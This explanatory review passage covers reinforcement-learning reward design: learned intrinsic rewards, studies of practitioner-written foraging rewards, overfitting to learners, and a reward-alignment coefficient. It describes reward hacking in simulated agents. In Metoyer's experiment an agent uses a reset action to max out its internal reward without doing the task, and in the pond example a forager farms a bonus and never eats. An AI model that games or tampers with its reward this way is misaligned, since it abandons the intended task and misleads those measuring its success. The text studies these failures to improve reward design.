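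Reversing the controls is therefore an easy test for the reward to pass. An untrained policy hasn't yet learned what each button does, so if the reward doesn't depend on which button is pressed, swapping the labels makes no difference to learning.

In a harder test, the researchers gave a reward trained on policy-gradient agents to agents that used Q-learning. It helped them too, which was not guaranteed, because the best internal reward depends on the agent. A reward trained for Q-learning might have helped even more.

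New actions can also ruin a reward with memory. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards based on four "needs", which an agent relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing something. The needs act as a memory of the current episode. Under the winning reward, for example, only the first pickup counts.

This reward transferred to a task that the search had not used, in which the agent has to find a key and open a locked door. Metoyer scored agents by their success rate averaged over all of training. The winning reward scored 0.457, compared with 0.004 for the designer reward alone. A hand-built reward that specified which key and door events mattered scored 0.768.

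Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero. By taking it at the start of an episode, the agent earned the maximum internal reward for that episode and could gain no more by picking up the key or opening the door. On one of the original tasks, its score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that other agents achieved with the designer reward alone. Unlike diagonal moves, which change only how an agent gets around, the reset action let the agent alter the record used to calculate its reward.

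### Later work on robots and memory

Later research supports the finding that a recurrent reward can train memoryless policies, but it also shows limits. In the closest follow-up, *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) trained a recurrent reward network for simulated robot arms whose policies had no memory and could not observe the goal position. They treated the reward network as a second reinforcement-learning agent whose actions were the rewards it gave, instead of differentiating through the policy's learning. This takes less computation per update, but the training signal can be noisier.

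Each arm had only 4,000 steps to learn a task such as pressing a button or closing a door. In all three tasks tested, arms trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than arms trained with a detailed hand-written reward. The learned reward worked equally well for goal positions not used in its training. When Pappalardo and colleagues trained it on ten types of task and tested it on five others, it still helped, but success rates were considerably lower. A learned function that scored each action directly, instead of giving rewards, worked slightly better overall.

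A reward function with memory helps a policy without memory only if training can store the missing information in the policy's weights before that information goes out of date. In Empty Rooms, the goal stays in place for up to 20,000 steps, which leaves plenty of time. In the foraging world, the hidden worm moves after every meal, so a policy that responds to rewards only through gradual learning would probably struggle to follow it.

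Malegaonkar and Patil tested a similar difficulty with hand-built bonuses. In one of their worlds, the agent has to discover an invisible path and goes back to the start whenever it steps off. It has only 128 steps per episode, so it must remember its mistakes within the episode. A novelty bonus raised the success rate of one policy with memory from 17% to 63%, but lowered that of a memoryless policy from 6% to almost zero. The bonus kept a record of what the agent had seen, but the memoryless policy could not use that record to choose its next step. A learned reward with memory might do less harm, but a memoryless policy still could not use the reward's record to choose its steps.

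Keeping the memory only in the reward has another drawback. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) points out that a reward based on history makes even a fully observable task partially observable, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. An agent that predicts future reward from the current state alone may therefore make biased predictions. Zheng and colleagues' agents have this problem too, but their training method can partly allow for it, because it scores each reward function by how well these same agents do with it.

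Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, avoided the bias by leaving the reward unchanged. They paired a simple Q-learner with a recurrent network that remembered past actions, and gave the two equal weight in choosing each action. The Q-learner could then learn the true value of each action. On a task with ten actions of unknown value, the pair earned an average of 87.7 over 100 steps, compared with 72.9 for a standard exploration rule. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's error margins and significance tests conflict.

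Several of the researchers behind the recurrent reward later worked on learning the whole update rule, which determines how an agent changes its weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) trained one such rule across many lives, each with a different agent. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) trained another on 57 Atari games and found that it also worked well in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions. These rules learn from the designer's reward and replace the agent's learning method, so they cannot be given to an existing Q-learner as the recurrent reward was.

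## Foraging rewards tested on other learning algorithms

The best internal reward depends on the agent, so a reward that suits one forager may be poor for another. In 2023, Booth and colleagues tested this by comparing how well the same rewards worked with different learners. They reused the hungry–thirsty world, where a forager can eat only when it is not thirsty.

### Thousands of rewards and several learners

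In this version, a forager trains over many episodes of 200 steps. Its score is the total number of training steps on which it is not hungry. Each reward consists of four numbers, listed in order for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The food-only reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], and the best reward from 2009 is [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5].

The researchers allowed nine values for each number, dropped rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, and kept 5,196. For each reward and each setting of the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, they trained ten Q-learning foragers for 2,000 episodes.

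The researchers also tried three methods that use neural networks. DDQN trains a network to estimate Q-values, while A2C and PPO train one to choose actions directly. Training each agent takes minutes with these methods, so the researchers tested only 107 rewards, for 5,000 episodes each. Participants in the study described below wrote all 107.

The researchers ranked the rewards by score under each learner and compared each pair of rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of reward pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

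| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
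| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on which of two rewards is better only about 54% of the time. This may exaggerate the problem, because tau counts every pair equally, and if many rewards fail under both settings, the order among those rewards is mostly noise.

The comparisons of winning rewards avoid that difficulty. Booth and colleagues took the best reward for one Q-learning setting and tested it in that setting against the top three from another, over 1,000 trials. The setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests. The best reward also differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the food-only reward.

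For Q-learning with γ = 0.99, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Unlike the best reward of 2009, it does not depend on thirst. These agents trained for 400,000 steps, more than five times as long as the earlier ones, so they may have had less need of a reward for drinking.

Some rewards did well with one learner and badly with another. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], foragers were fed on about 47 of every 200 steps when γ was 0.8, but on only 6 when it was 0.99. The likely reason is the same optimistic start that the hunger penalty gave foragers in the Boxes world, where it helped them. This reward is a bonus of 1.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, minus 1 at every step. Subtracting 1 per step acts like raising every starting Q-value, by 5 when γ is 0.8 and by 100 when it is 0.99. A forager that starts with values 100 too high has to try almost everything many times before the bonus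 can guide it.

With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN foragers totalled 232,055 fed steps and A2C foragers totalled 107. The researchers chose this reward because the difference was so extreme. In 30 new trials the averages were closer, at about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. A forager that waits at the water, hungry but not thirsty, gets 0.2 per step, and the A2C agents may have settled for that.

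### Rewards written by practitioners

In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To watch this process, the researchers gave 30 people an hour to train the best forager they could. All had experience of reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 one. Every available algorithm could learn from the food-only reward, but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate one.

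The researchers then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward, without any learning, and checked whether it got the forager as much food as the best behaviour under the food-only reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants, or 53%, had written a reward whose optimal behaviour was wrong in some layouts.

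One participant submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and thirst is worse than hunger. This makes sense as a ranking of situations, but an agent adds up its rewards, so a forager with this reward does best to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* calls the same mistake conflating reward with value, since being at the water is valuable only because it makes eating possible.

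The study also looked for rewards that participants had fitted to one learner. The researchers trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward a participant had tried. They called the submitted reward overfit if a discarded reward kept the forager fed for at least four more steps per episode than the submitted one did with at least one of these learners. Fifteen of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easier layouts had submitted an overfit reward.

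One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The second reward is very roughly the first multiplied by 100. Multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect on the planners in the worm worlds, but it can disrupt the training of a neural network.

The test behind the 68% figure is looser than the paper's definition of overfitting. The paper calls a reward overfit if it beats some other reward with the designer's learner but loses to it across a wider range of learners. The test of participants' rewards did not check the first condition, because it ignored the algorithms and settings the participants had chosen. Some of the 15 may have submitted a reward that was worse with every learner, including their own.

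### A score for reward alignment

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to check a reward before training an agent on it. A person who knows the task ranks several recorded stretches of behaviour, called trajectories. A program ranks the same trajectories by the total discounted reward each would earn. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, with a correction for ties:

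coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a driving reward totals 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

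The formula does not involve a learner. Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, as long as the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in the 4 × 4 hungry–thirsty world. In each round, a participant saw two rewards, mostly taken or adapted from those in the Booth study, and chose the one they thought would train better foragers. The researchers determined the correct choice by training agents with Q-learning and two closely related algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA, under many settings. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. Participants also found the task less demanding with the coefficient.

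The test's setup favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from counting fed steps, the same measure used to decide which reward was better, and a real expert's ranking would be less exact.

The published scores also show that some rewards fail for reasons mostly unrelated to overfitting. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty. Averaged over all the learners and settings, each of these rewards kept foragers fed for fewer than two steps in 200. Every other reward kept them fed for at least 29 steps, and the best possible is about 96. The learner can still matter, because DDQN had done fairly well with a reward of this kind in the Booth study.

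In a follow-up outside foraging, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. Only five practitioners worked without the coefficient, and the average and standard error for that group imply that agents landed on the pad almost every time for one of them and almost never for the other four.

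### Whether a reward should state the task or serve the learner

Sorg and colleagues run the search to fit the reward to the agent's limits. Many of the winning rewards would count as overfit by the Booth definition, because they beat other rewards with one agent but would probably lose to some of them across a wide range of agents.

The critics focus on how rewards are used once they have been chosen. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lectures by Knox, a co-author of the Booth study, advises designers, as Sutton and Barto do, to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues had examined eight papers on self-driving cars that added behavioural hints to the reward. None described the hints separately from the true reward, and three reported their results as accumulated reward. Comparisons between algorithms are unfair when a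 fitted reward becomes the measure of success. If removing one component of an algorithm lowers its score, the component may have been useful, or the reward may merely have been fitted to the complete algorithm.

A small example shows how both sides can be right. A forager wakes at its nest, where one of its five actions takes it to a pond and the others do nothing. At the pond it can stay or go to the food, which it eats on arrival. It then sleeps for three steps and wakes at the nest, so it can eat at most once every five steps. The food-only reward is 1 per meal, and the alternative adds 0.5 for every step that ends at the pond.

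| Forager | Food-only reward | With the pond bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares only immediate rewards | One meal per 9 steps | One meal per 5 steps |
| Plans far ahead | One meal per 5 steps | Never eats |

With the food-only reward, the short-sighted forager has no reason to prefer any action at the nest, so it needs five tries on average to leave. The bonus draws it to the pond, where it chooses a meal worth 1 over another 0.5 for staying. The far-sighted forager compares whole plans, and it stays at the pond because staying earns 0.5 per step, while foraging earns (0.5 + 1)/5, or 0.3.

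The pond reward is therefore as good as any reward can be for the short-sighted forager, but it also misstates the task. The alignment coefficient measures only how well the reward matches the task, not how well it works for this forager. For example, suppose the forager eats nine meals in one life of 45 steps, five in another, and none in a third because it waits at the pond. The designer ranks the lives in that order, but the reward ranks the third life first. The two rankings agree on one pair of lives and disagree on two, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

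A bonus of 0.1 would have suited both foragers, because staying at the pond would then yield 0.1 per step and foraging 0.22. But a search that scored rewards only with the short-sighted forager would not favor 0.1 over any other bonus between 0 and 1, since they all give that forager the same number of meals. The range that suits both foragers also depends on the world. If foragers slept for 98 steps after each meal, any bonus above about 0.01 would keep the far-sighted one at the pond.

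Much of the disagreement disappears if the designer keeps two rewards. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the problem and another as a setting of the learning algorithm, the same separation that Sorg and colleagues make between the designer reward and the internal reward. The danger is losing the reward that specifies the problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, describes reward design as a teacher replacing the original reward with one crafted to speed up learning.

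Some disagreement remains about which internal rewards are acceptable. Knox suggests considering hints that don't change the ranking of behaviours, such as potential-based shaping, but these cannot help the hidden-worm forager. Knox also counts a hint as safe if an outer algorithm with the true reward controls its use, which is roughly how the foraging searches work. That protection ends if someone uses the winning reward elsewhere without scoring it again.

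Keeping two rewards also doesn't help if the designer reward is wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

### What to record when reusing a searched reward

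A designer who passes on a searched reward should also pass on the designer reward and explain how to total it over a life, because the internal reward doesn't measure whether the agent is succeeding. They should also give the algorithm, learning rate, exploration, planning depth, memory, starting values and discount factor of the agent used in the search. The most important detail for the pond reward is that the forager looked only one step ahead. The description should also cover the layouts, the length of life and the available actions, since a new action can ruin a reward, as Metoyer's reset action did.

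Published descriptions of such experiments are often incomplete. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only one of the ten papers it reviewed fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

The reward's score should come from new runs, because a search tends to pick candidates that scored well partly by luck. When Metoyer retested the three best rewards from one search with new random seeds, all three scored lower, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three best from a random search scored slightly higher on retesting, so the size of this effect varies.

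Even with a full record, the designer has to test the reward again with the new agent. Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return side by side during training. With the far-sighted forager and the pond bonus, the internal reward would rise towards 0.5 per step while the number of meals fell to zero or stayed there.
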